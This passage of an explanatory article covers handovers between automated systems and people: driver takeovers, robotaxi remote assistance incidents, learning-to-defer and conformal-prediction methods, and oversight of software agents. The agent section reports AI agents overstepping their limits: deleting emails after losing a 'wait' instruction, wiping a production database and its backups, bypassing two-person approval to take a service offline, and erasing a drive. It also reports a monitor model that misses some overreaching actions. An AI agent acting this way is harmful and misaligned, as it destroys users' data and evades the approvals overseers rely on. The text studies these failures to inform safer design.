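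Cameras and steering-wheel sensors can detect where drivers are looking and whether their hands are in place, but the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment would have passed both checks. De Winter and other researchers tested a different design with 91 people in a simulator. The person drives, and the computer takes over only when an eye tracker detects that the person is distracted. The car does not indicate that the backup is active, so that drivers will not come to rely on it. This design could keep drivers in practice, but they would lose the free time that makes automation attractive.

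Explanations might shorten the understanding stage. The Delft request did not include a reason for taking over, and did not need one because the reason never changed. A message such as "obstacle in lane" would give drivers more information, but at 100 kilometres per hour they travel 28 metres for each second they spend reading it. If the software has misidentified the event, the message may also lead the driver to look for the wrong thing. Victor and colleagues found that general explanations before a drive appear to be too weak by themselves.

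With *shared control*, the driver and the car can steer or brake together, which makes the handover less abrupt. Regulation 157 lets the car reduce its steering support gradually after a takeover and requires emergency braking to remain on. Shared control can also cause accidental takeovers. A Tesla owner in the study of disengagements said that if the wheel jerks while your hands are on it, you will automatically switch the system off. Regulation 157 requires protection against unintentional deactivation.

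Drivers can also practise handling rare events. Bainbridge pointed out that a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training should teach general strategies as well as specific responses. Practice with silent failures might be particularly useful, because it would give drivers reason to suspect that the car has missed something. In the earlier example, raising that suspicion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 saved 0.6 seconds. The benefit might fade after a few months of uneventful driving, and a carmaker would have to persuade its customers to take the training.

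### Carmakers retreat to Level 2

The United Nations lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, but people can use such a system in far fewer places. Countries also have to change their own laws, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as examples of those that have. In January 2026, a UN working group considered amending 11 vehicle regulations, including 157, to fit automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs publishes excerpts from the session).

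Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. It worked at up to 60 kilometres per hour, later raised to 95. According to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, the American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Mercedes left the system out of its updated S-Class in 2026. BMW sold its own version, Personal Pilot L3, from 2024 until mid-2026. It worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, according to the Czech motoring site Auto.cz in *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Stellantis had shelved its planned system in 2025.

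Reports differ on whether Mercedes has given up on Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* describes a plan to skip it and go straight to Level 4 after 2030. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company is still working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 kilometres per hour, with no date. The Auto.cz account looks more accurate because it cites several 2026 statements by Mercedes managers. BMW also says it is still developing Level 3.

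For now, both companies are concentrating on more capable Level 2 systems. These fall under a separate United Nations regulation, number 171, which allows a car on a motorway to steer itself without the driver's hands on the wheel and to start its own lane changes. The driver must still watch the road and remains responsible.

### Should carmakers skip conditional automation?

The companies gave mainly commercial reasons for withdrawing the systems. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Few people will pay €6,000 or more for something that works only in motorway traffic jams. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that takeovers proved unsafe. A version that works at 130 kilometres per hour would be much more useful, but it would have to detect problems much further ahead, because a car covers more than twice as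 much ground per second at that speed as at 60.

FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* also makes a safety argument for skipping Level 3. It is hard to guarantee that a Level 3 car will drive safely for several seconds after detecting a hazard, in conditions it may not fully interpret. FleetPoint says that Level 2 avoids this problem because the driver stays engaged at all times. That claim is hard to accept given Victor and colleagues' results, in which more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, even though they were supposed to stay engaged. A Level 2 car can also leave the driver to deal with an emergency that Regulation 157 would require a Level 3 car to handle.

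Another argument for Level 3 is that the manufacturer is liable while the system is driving, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to keep the system within conditions it can handle. That may partly explain the low speed limits. At Level 2, the driver is usually liable for a failure that the manufacturer's engineers were better placed to foresee.

A better argument for going directly to Level 4 is that a car that reliably meets Regulation 157 no longer depends much for its safety on a driver who may be asleep. The regulation already requires the car to handle emergencies, drive on for ten seconds without help and stop by itself. The driver is still useful after the car has stopped, because they can immediately drive it around a blocked lane or out of an ambulance's way, while a car with nobody at the wheel may have to wait for remote staff.

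## Help from remote operators

When a driverless taxi can't handle a situation, a remote operator can help in one of two ways. In *remote assistance*, the operator answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software still controls its motion. In *remote driving*, or teleoperation, the operator steers and accelerates the car over a wireless link.

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the work of remote operators. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff for Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers, who might advise a human driver about an unusual road closure but can't drive the truck. May Mobility, Waymo and Zoox also told Markey that they don't drive their cars remotely. Tesla does so as a last resort.

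### From the question to the resumed trip

Waymo's letter to Markey describes how a request works. The car's software sends one when it encounters something ambiguous, even if the car could confidently continue. A work-assignment system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle.

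While a request is pending, the software keeps making its own decisions, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. An answer takes seconds on average. If the software still needs it, it checks the advice against what the sensors now detect and can then follow, delay or reject it. The agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room. The agent then proposes rejoining the road, and the car continues its trip.

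Help that takes a few seconds to arrive is too late to prevent most collisions. Waymo says its cars' requests for help aren't meant to prevent them, so the car has to stay safe on its own while it waits.

Remote agents can do more after a collision. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over after a collision without waiting for an agent to confirm that one has happened. The Cruise crash of October 2023 suggests that pulling over is safe only if the car can rule out that a person is underneath it.

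### What the companies disclosed

The letters from Waymo and Tesla differ in how much they reveal.

| | Waymo, 17 February 2026 | Tesla, 26 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on duty | About 70, for more than 3,000 cars | Not disclosed |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Network delay, one way | Median of about 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | Not disclosed |
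| Assistance | Answers and suggested paths | Advice, new waypoints, short nudges forward or back |
| Direct control | None, except a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, never used outside training | Can begin at 2 mph or less, then up to 10 mph |

Press reports of Waymo's 70 agents and delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds match the company's own letter. Those delays cover only transmission, not the time an agent needs to look at the scene and answer. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 7 metres in 250 milliseconds and 290 metres in ten seconds. For remote assistance, the time it takes to reach an agent and get an answer therefore matters far more than the distance to the Philippines.

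Remote driving is more sensitive to network delay, because the video has to reach the operator and the command has to get back to the car. At Waymo's median US delay, the round trip would take 300 milliseconds. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites research in which a delay that short made people drive worse. No federal rule limits the delay, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that companies appear to decide for themselves what is safe. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation.

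Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo did not say in their replies how often their vehicles request help. Waymo's staffing gives an upper limit on its rate, though the true rate may be far lower. Its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or 23,800 an hour. If each request took a minute, 70 agents could handle 4,200 an hour, so the cars could average no more than one request every 5.7 miles without building up a queue.

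### A wrong answer beside a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

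The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, and nobody was hit.

The NTSB has not said what images the agent saw. A flashing light can be dark in a single frame, and passing cars may have briefly hidden the stop arms. Or the agent may have had a clear view and misread it. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, though there is no evidence that it did here. The agent's distance from the scene is an unlikely cause, since the agent was in the United States and the bus was standing still.

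The car's ability to reject bad advice did not help. Software can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has less reason to reject an answer to a question that it could not settle itself. It could still give its own estimate some weight. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

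*0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%*

When children are boarding, a 32% chance is easily high enough to justify waiting or asking a second agent. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not said how its software combined the agent's answer with its own estimate. The company had recalled its software over school buses the month before.

### Five Tesla crashes under remote driving

By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports two more from August.

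| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

No passengers were aboard in the July and January crashes or the two in August, and the reports of the last four crashes list only property damage. In the July and January crashes, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help. According to Tesla's account of the January crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the operator took over while the car was stopped and drove straight ahead into the barricade, which scraped the front-left fender and tyre.

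Tesla says the Houston stump was hidden. The operator was trying to get the car off a grassy slope at the end of a dead-end road. A faster connection would not have revealed the stump, though someone on foot might have found it. The other obstacles were large, and Tesla has not said whether they were in view of the cameras. But judging a narrow gap from video is hard, and a remote driver can't feel a wheel touch the kerb. These difficulties could explain the two August crashes, which both happened in tight spaces at walking pace or less.

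Higher speed makes any error harder to correct. If the operator takes one second to react and the round trip adds 0.3 seconds (Waymo's figure, since Tesla gives none), a car covers about 5.2 metres at 9 miles per hour and 1.2 metres at 2 miles per hour. Waymo's unused tool is limited to 2 miles per hour, while Tesla lets its operators drive up to five times as fast.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Crash reports include only collisions, so they don't show how many interventions went well. Even if the collision rate were known, it would be hard to compare with the rate for ordinary driving, because operators take over where the software is already stuck. Tesla reasonably argues that remote driving lets the operator move a badly placed car at once instead of waiting for someone to reach it.

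### When many cars ask at once

Seventy agents can serve 3,000 cars because the cars normally need help at different times. Suppose each car independently sends a one-minute request about every 86 minutes. The agents then get about 35 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about six, so they would almost never get more than 70. In a power cut, the requests are no longer independent, because cars across the area reach dark traffic lights within minutes of each other.

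If 1,000 cars each send a one-minute request at the same moment, the wait for the last car is roughly

*requests × time per request / agents = 1,000 × 1 / 70 ≈ 14 minutes*

The average wait is 6.7 minutes. If only half the agents are certified to answer that question, the last car waits about 28 minutes. Meanwhile, stopped cars may block other cars, which then need help too.

Reducing the last car's wait to one minute would take 500 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. But if nine in ten of the cars could settle the question themselves, the existing 70 agents would be enough.

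### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) describes some Waymos stopping at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and others stopping in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. These checks, introduced early in Waymo's deployment, had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, the requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo says its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

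The city's account is harsher. Its transportation authority, the SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo data that city officials cited. Wang's version is more plausible, because one car can stall several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across six cities two months later. That is about one long stoppage for every four or five dark traffic signals crossed, though ordinary gridlock may have caused some of the stoppages.

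People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least one Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff also struggled to reach the company, and in one case waited almost an hour. Waymo said the same surge in requests had slowed responses on its hotline for first responders.

The two sides also give different reasons for why the service stopped, though both may be true. Waymo says it paused when officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company and asked it to remove the cars immediately, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

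At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described its changes. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark intersections without contacting an agent. It has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

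Removing the need for the car to request help is a better remedy than hiring hundreds more remote agents, but it returns the decision to the car. During the outage, police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections. A Waymo mishandled a similar situation the following May.

The change also applies only to power cuts, so it would not have helped on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos stalled in San Francisco in the gridlock after a fireworks display and several ran out of charge (The Next Web, *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026).

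A larger outage could bring down the wireless network too. The cars would then get no remote assistance, according to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but hundreds of cars would be looking for one at the same time.

### Police and firefighters as backup drivers

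Someone standing beside the car can see the whole scene and doesn't need a network connection to move it. Police officers and firefighters are often the first people there. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders around the world to deal with its cars. About 1,000 first responders in San Francisco have taken its online course, according to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*.

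During the response to a shooting in Austin, an officer in contact with Waymo needed nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive a robotaxi into a nearby garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that an ambulance had to find another route, but police said the delay had no serious consequences. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

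Waymo has a roadside team for stuck cars. *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, published by Briefly, summarises TechCrunch's finding that first responders moved the cars in at least six cases. In one, near Redwood City, a remote worker told a 911 dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned everyone around but the car could not turn. The worker wanted officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. This may be the same car that got stuck at the Woodside grass fire. The worker understood the problem but could not drive the car out, because Waymo has chosen not to use remote driving. That choice avoids crashes like Tesla's but leaves police to do some of the driving.

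Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming a roadside assistance service, Landymore reports in Futurism. When Waymo pointed to its training programme at the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that the company still seemed to expect first responders to do the job and was only offering to train them better. The Stanford CIS analysis describes the first responders' work as in effect a subsidy for the development and operation of automated vehicles.

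Waymo later said it had added the manual override on request. That doesn't answer Mahmood's complaint, because firefighters may want to be able to move a car out of the way without being regularly relied on to do it. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on first responders.

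## Machines that ask a person before they act

*Deferral* is a system's decision to ask a person instead of acting on its own answer. A kitchen robot holding a bowl or a software agent about to delete a file can usually wait for a reply, but a car in moving traffic seldom can. Deferral works only if the system can identify which actions are doubtful and asks rarely enough that people keep reading the questions.

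### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the system's action is wrong, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a question. The system should ask when

*p × C > c*

If an error does 100 times as much harm as a question, the system should act without asking only when it is more than 99% confident. If an error does only twice as much harm, the system can act when it is more than 50% confident. The harm from a question includes the delay, the person's time, and some of the attention they would have given to later questions.

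This rule assumes that the person is always right. If the person gives a wrong answer with probability h, asking costs c + h × C on average, and the system should ask only when

*p > c / C + h*

With a person who is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold for p in the first example rises from 1% to 6%.

The rule also needs an accurate p. Suppose the software estimates p at 0.5% for an unfamiliar event when the true value is 20%. The software will act without asking, which on average is as bad as asking 20 questions. Overconfident software therefore fails to ask when the person's help would be most valuable.

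### Learning to defer

A fixed confidence threshold ignores differences in how well people handle different cases. A framework called learning to defer trains a system on cases that include both a person's answer and the correct one, so that the system can estimate when the person is likely to do better than it would. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) credits David Madras and colleagues with introducing the framework in 2018.

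Here is an invented example with two kinds of medical image, in which a question costs 1 and an error costs 100.

| | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Cost if the model decides | Cost if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 10% | 20% | 10 | 21 |
| Image with a rare marking | 5% | 1% | 5 | 2 |

The model should decide on the blurred images itself and ask a person about the rest, even though it makes fewer errors on the rest. A confidence threshold would tend to do the opposite.

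*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) points out that a model with limited data or capacity can concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. A harder problem is that the expert may have information the model lacks. A doctor who has talked to the patient may be right about an image that no one else could interpret, and the model has to predict that the doctor will be right without access to the conversation.

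The people a machine can ask also differ, and their availability changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a method that keeps learning whom to ask. In one test, it classified slightly corrupted pictures and could consult three groups of human labellers. It sent pictures to the groups better suited to them and was more accurate than the method it was compared with.

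This approach is weak on unfamiliar inputs because the system learns when to ask from the same data it uses to learn the task. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested it on photographs of the back of the eye. The learned rules became less reliable when the researchers blurred the images or added noise. With one method, lowering the penalty for asking sometimes led the system to ask less often. The study concludes that poor handling of unfamiliar data limits the practical use of these methods.

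### Conformal prediction in a robot planner

*Conformal prediction* instead uses past cases to work out how far to trust a model's stated probabilities, which may be wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to KnowNo, a planner that uses a language model to choose a robot's next step.

In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave while a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. The language model writes up to four possible actions, and the planner adds one more, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

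Beforehand, the researchers collect N calibration cases and mark the correct option in each. Each case gets the score

*score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct option*

They choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the score q at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new case, the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

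Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and ε is 15%. The planner uses the score at position 100 × 0.85 = 85. If that score is 0.8, the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. With both bowls in view, the model might give the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, so the robot asks which one the person meant. With only the plastic bowl in view, the model might give it 0.93, and the robot goes ahead.

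The method guarantees that

*chance that the kept options include the correct one ≥ 1 − ε*

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the planner keeps the correct option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. A worse model leads to a lower threshold, so the planner keeps more options and asks more often.

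For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. They score each task by the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the complete plan. Labeling their 400 calibration cases took about four hours for these longer tasks and an hour and a half for single steps.

Besides similar cases, the guarantee requires the person to answer correctly, the text given to the model to describe the objects correctly, and the robot to be able to carry out the plan.

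### Why a novel event breaks the guarantee

If an event is unlike every calibration case, its score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. For example, a model with no information that a new kind of plastic bowl melts might give a wrong action a score of 0.97. Only that action would pass the threshold, so the robot would carry it out without asking.

The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold even if the system fails at every novel event. Suppose 2% of cases are novel and the planner drops the correct option in all of them. If it keeps the correct option in 86.7% of the others, the overall rate is still 85%.

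The model's doubt also won't always show up as a strange set of options. In the example above, the five probabilities add up to 1, so at least one must be 0.2 or more, and the planner can never reject every option. The option "not listed here" helps, but only if the model gives it enough probability.

Later studies confirm that the method must be calibrated under the conditions in which it will be used. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a test. In the tasks where the method failed badly, the distance between the old and new distributions of scores was 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) changed only the settings used to run the models. With a target of 90%, eight small language models averaged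 90.2% when the researchers calibrated and tested them with the same settings, but the guarantee did not carry over to different settings. An engineer who adjusts how a model runs may therefore need to calibrate it again.

Some shifts can be corrected. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) presents methods for handling a change in the mix of groups, such as when a robot moves from an office to a home and gets more requests about food. The methods use a second model to estimate which group a case belongs to, so a group absent from the data would probably still be a problem.

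### How often the robots asked

The table gives results for KnowNo and for *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), which trained a small language model to leave fewer unnecessary options.

| Test | Target | Correct plans, with help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 58% of steps |
| Ren and colleagues, office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 67% of tasks |
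| *CoFineLLM*, familiar objects | 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% of steps |
| *CoFineLLM*, new objects | 95% | 98.1% | 6% of steps |

KnowNo met its targets, whereas always acting on the most likely option gave a correct plan only 41% of the time with the toy food and 62% in the kitchen. But a robot that asks about two-thirds of its tasks still needs much of its owner's attention. Ordinary use might require fewer questions, because the tests contained many deliberately ambiguous instructions. The kitchen robot also completed only 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

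The *CoFineLLM* results look much better, but the tasks were easier. The model moved through a small grid, choosing among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Without special training, it needed help at every step. With ordinary training it needed help at 12.7% of steps, and with the new method at 9.7%.

The result with new objects is encouraging because the researchers did not recalibrate. However, only the objects and the layout changed (to fire hydrants, traffic cones and cars on a smaller grid). The robot's four kinds of task and its actions stayed the same. Replacing a ball with a hydrant is a much smaller change than an event that calls for a different kind of response.

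*DROM* (2026) comes closer to testing for novelty. Its robot arm has a fixed list of skills, and the researchers gave it some requests that matched none of them. The method correctly left no options for any of these requests. It also left none for some ordinary requests with unusual wording, so having no options left is only a rough sign of novelty. The system passed uncertain requests to a larger language model instead of a person, and that model classified 389 of 520 (about 75%) correctly.

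### Unclear instructions and missing skills

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses. But when an object is unfamiliar, the instruction may be clear and the robot may still lack the skill to follow it. Asking the person what they want would not help in that case.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot arm that distinguishes between not knowing what a person meant and not having a suitable movement. Before the arm moves, its software generates ten possible sequences of movements, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and gives each one a probability of matching the instruction, with "none of the above" as a further option. The software then uses conformal prediction to narrow down the options. If one movement is left, the robot performs it. If several options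 are left, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to guide the arm by remote control.

The model was too confident when it rated the outcomes directly. For example, someone might tell the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole, the model tends to approve them and overlook that the person may be left-handed. The model did better when it first had to list what the person might mean and how likely each meaning was.

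In a task with a cup and two bins, the robot arm needed human effort during 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control network disagreed. In a harder task with a block and two holes, the method barely improved on the watching person (5% compared with 6%), although that person had to watch all the time. Being able to ask also raised success on ambiguous instructions by about 15 percentage points, which is only three more successes in the 20 trials for each condition.

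### Predicting how a person would fix a fault

A *transfer-of-control event* is a moment when a machine stops and hands a problem to a person. If people keep solving the same problems for the machine, it could learn from their solutions and ask less often. Wolter and Gomaa (2025), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Autonomous Systems*, tested this with a simulated industrial vacuum cleaner. Thirty non-experts received general complaints, such as that the robot was driving slowly. They could reveal the readings of 20 sensors and then choose among 26 actions.

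The researchers kept 570 sequences, averaging 12.8 steps each, and trained a network to predict the next step. They then gave it each of the study's 20 faults and let it check sensors until it took an action. That first action solved five of the faults (25%), compared with about 3% for random choices.

If a wrong attempt did no harm, the machine could usefully try its own solution before calling someone. But 15 of its 20 first actions did not solve the problem. Under the deferral rule, asking would be the better choice if a wrong action could flood a floor or damage a motor. The people were slow but effective. After unusually long or short sequences were removed, only six of the rest ended without a solution.

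The test used the same faults as the training data, so the study suggests that a machine can learn to handle some recurring faults but gives no evidence about new ones. The network's predictions became much less accurate after the fourth step. They were also worse when the network had to continue a long sequence of human steps, probably because untrained people took many detours. For now, using the network to suggest a next step to an operator seems more promising than letting it act alone.

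### An inbox that was too large

Software agents can take many actions before anyone checks what they have done. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she agreed. She wrote on X that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

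Yue's real inbox was much larger, and it triggered *compaction*. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue said her instruction to wait was lost in this step. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who sent an agent several stop commands from her phone without effect. She had to go to her computer to end the program, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. It is not clear why the commands failed, but some agents read new messages only between stretches of work, which would explain it.

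A person would find a large inbox ordinary and would not forget the condition because there were more emails than expected. The failure resembles the Waymo crash in which the car seems to have stopped following an officer's order to halt once traffic hid the officer. In both cases, the system stopped acting on a restriction that still applied.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against others. A restriction in the email account itself would have been safer. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing Yue's instruction.

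At a company called PocketOS, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups stored with it. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment and used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains, but the token also gave it control over the company's live systems. Someone watching closely might have noticed the command, but would hardly have had time to understand it and stop it.

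### Confirmation, pause and undo

When an action takes seconds and its effects are permanent, an AI system has to ask before it acts. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose three levels of oversight based on risk. An agent can carry out low-risk actions alone, but it needs a person's explicit confirmation for medium-risk actions, with the evidence laid out, and an independent check for high-risk ones. They also want a separate program to decide which actions need approval, so that a mistake by the model cannot remove the safeguard.

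This makes sense, but someone still has to sort actions into levels, and the risk of an action can depend on unusual circumstances. Deleting a temporary folder is harmless unless it contains the only copy of something. A cautious rule would therefore classify an action by the worst it could do with the agent's current permissions, even if the agent then has to ask some extra questions.

An approval step can also fail because the agent is able to bypass it. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but this access let Kiro make them without it. Kiro deleted and rebuilt an environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

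A pause button works only if it has a working connection to the program that is acting and there is enough time to intervene. Among the 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed, 60 left no useful time to intervene, and 54 of those involved highly autonomous systems. In 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to stop the system or transfer control to a person. The sample consists of publicly reported failures, so these counts don't show how often pausing works.

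An agent needs to ask fewer questions when its actions can be undone, because errors are less harmful. If deleted emails stay in a recoverable folder for 30 days, a wrong deletion might be only a few times as bad as an interruption to ask a question. But this works only if the action doesn't also destroy the means of recovery. At PocketOS, the backups disappeared with the database. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's temporary files, erased a whole section of a user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

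Some actions cannot be undone. One agent exploring a booking system removed another customer from a waiting list and could not restore the customer's place when asked. A preview could have helped by showing the user which records the agent was about to change.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence on how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have been supervising it as it worked instead of approving each action in advance. Supervision is reasonable when users can restore the code, but it would not stop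 a deletion that takes nine seconds.

In another 2026 article, on the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests may well be harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. A better test would include some harmful requests and count how many people refuse them. Still, there is good reason to expect approval to become a habit. Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies in which people often accepted wrong recommendations from AI systems, and explanations did not reliably fix this. Someone who approves requests all day is in much the same position as a driver who supervises reliable automation.

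Auto mode has a second model check the agent's actions instead. Anthropic found that the second model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of actions in which an agent had really gone beyond its instructions. The 17% figure is based on only 52 examples, of which the model missed about nine. This check is probably better than a person who approves everything but worse than one who reads each request carefully.

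An agent could preserve some of that care by asking less often and more clearly. "Delete 4,312 emails permanently?" gives someone a reason to stop, while the hundredth request to run a command does not. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest requiring people to write their reasons for important actions in their own words. This would be tedious for every file but seems worth the effort for a production database.

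### Chat assistants and users in crisis

A chat assistant can also face rare situations in which it should involve a person. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

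The model that writes an assistant's answers can respond to such signs directly, or a separate classifier can read the conversation to detect them. Anthropic uses a classifier that displays a banner with helplines and other sources of support. Like novel scenes on the road, these conversations are so rare that most alarms are likely to be false. If a classifier detected 90% of the people at risk each week and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of its alarms would be real.

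Showing someone a helpline number by mistake does little harm, so the deferral rule supports showing it even when the person is unlikely to need it. Contacting relatives or the emergency services by mistake can do real harm, so it needs stronger evidence. OpenAI has people review signs of acute distress in teenagers' accounts before it alerts parents who have linked their account to their child's.

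A referral is weaker than the handovers in earlier sections because the user usually has to make the call. Until then, the assistant is still in the conversation and its next answer matters. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a system needs to both detect a dangerous input and respond in a way that accounts for what the user may do next. In their milder example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child picks a metal one.

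Both companies published measurements in 2025. Anthropic's figures come from *Protecting the well-being of our users*.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
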